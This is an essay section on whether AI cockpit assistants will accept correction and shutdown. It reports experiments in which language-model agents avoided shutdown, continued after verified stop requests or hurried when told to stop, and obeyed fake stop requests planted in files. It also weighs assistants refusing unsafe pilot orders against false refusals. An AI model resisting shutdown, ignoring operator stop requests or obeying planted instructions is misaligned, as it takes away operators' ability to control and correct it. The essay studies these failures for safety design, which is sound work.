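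When a policy keeps heading for the old airport, the new instruction may have had little influence on its output, as the robot arms that carried on with their original task suggest. This can look like resistance, but the two faults need different repairs. Engineers can tell them apart by training one copy of the policy with simulated vetoes and another without, then comparing the two on descents in which nobody vetoes anything. If only the first copy splits its turns, it learned to do so from the vetoes. If both copies fly the same way and a veto doesn't change what they do, the policy never learned to use the input.

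### Assistants built on language models

The objections to the parallel are weaker when the assistant is a general language model, because its training text includes descriptions of people switching machines off and it may be able to write messages to the pilot or operate other software. Researchers have not published shutdown tests of cockpit assistants, but they have tested language models working as software agents.

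Thorstad reviews a 2026 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by another team, explaining how to shut down removed the behavior in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that much of the apparent resistance came from unclear instructions, and that the results provide little evidence about situations in which continuing would be catastrophic.

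*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) made the instructions clearer. It inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and let the model check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In 63,000 tests, seven newer models failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Some verified the signature and continued anyway. Common explanations were that the task came first or was nearly finished. One model received a warning that it had almost used up its computing budget, ending with an order to stop, and took it as a reason to hurry.

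The team also ran the tests without the signature check, and separately planted fake stop requests in files that the models read. These are the results for one set of tasks:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check (%) | Did not comply, without it (%) | Stopped for a planted request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
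| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Models that readily obeyed real requests also tended to obey fake ones when they had no way to check the sender. A cockpit assistant that listens to the radio would face the same problem when a controller tells another aircraft to stop its descent. A physical button avoids this problem because only someone in the cockpit can press it.

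Without the signature check, 77 percent of the failures across both benchmarks were silent, meaning the model kept working instead of stopping or declining. In a cockpit, that would fail the fourth test, since the pilot would hear no "unable". Failure rates of a few percent are also far too high for a disconnect. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) recommends mechanisms that bypass an agent's reasoning to enforce a shutdown or a change of goal, which is how an autopilot's disconnect button already works. Designers could treat a new altitude floor the same way by sending it straight to the safety filter as well as to the language model. They can't do this for a request that needs interpretation, such as "keep it high for now".

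How much the corrigibility problem applies to an assistant therefore depends on what its designers connect it to. A language model that only turns speech into commands can get the commands wrong, but it has few ways to keep pursuing a goal that the pilot wants to change. A model that plans the route, decides which warnings to show and remembers its task for the whole flight has many more ways to do so.

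### Should an assistant refuse an unsafe order?

The corrections discussed so far all deserved obedience, but pilots also make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that complete obedience can lead to worse results. In the paper's model, a person who knows the goal gives orders but sometimes gives a bad one. One robot follows every order, while another uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and does whatever is best according to that estimate. If its model of the person is right, the second robot does at least as well on average, and better whenever the person is imperfect. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

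The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. The robot then disobeys too often and can do worse than one that follows every order. For example, if a pilot who has just smelled smoke orders a steep, bumpy descent, an assistant whose model covers only time, fuel and comfort would rate the order as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing something. The robot obeys a number of early orders while calculating what it would have done by itself. With the right kind of estimate, it should almost always agree with a person's first order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

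Aircraft already override pilots in some situations. Airbus' fly-by-wire airliners normally will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the sidestick, and the Guardrails filter kept a test pilot within limits that he was trying to break. Boeing's 777 also resists steep banks, but the pilot can overcome the resistance by pushing harder. Such protections can also act in error. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software that relied on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

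False alarms will probably outnumber justified refusals if unsafe orders are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unsafe, and the assistant catches every one but also wrongly flags one safe order in 1,000. Out of 10,000 orders, it refuses one unsafe order and about ten safe ones. That may still be worthwhile if the unsafe order would have killed everyone on board and a wrong refusal delays the pilot by a few seconds, but not if the pilot is trying to land a burning aircraft and can't override the refusal.

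Billings' sensible rule is that automation should take command only in situations designers have defined in advance. Automation can therefore enforce a fixed bank limit, because engineers can test the limit and pilots can learn it, but an assistant that estimates the pilot has made a mistake should at most give a warning.

It also matters who set the limit. If a pilot sets a floor of 8,000 ft and later orders a descent to 7,000 ft before the ridge, the assistant should point out the conflict once and descend if the pilot confirms. If the terrain ahead rises to 7,200 ft, there is good reason for a ground collision system to intervene even if the pilot has confirmed the descent.
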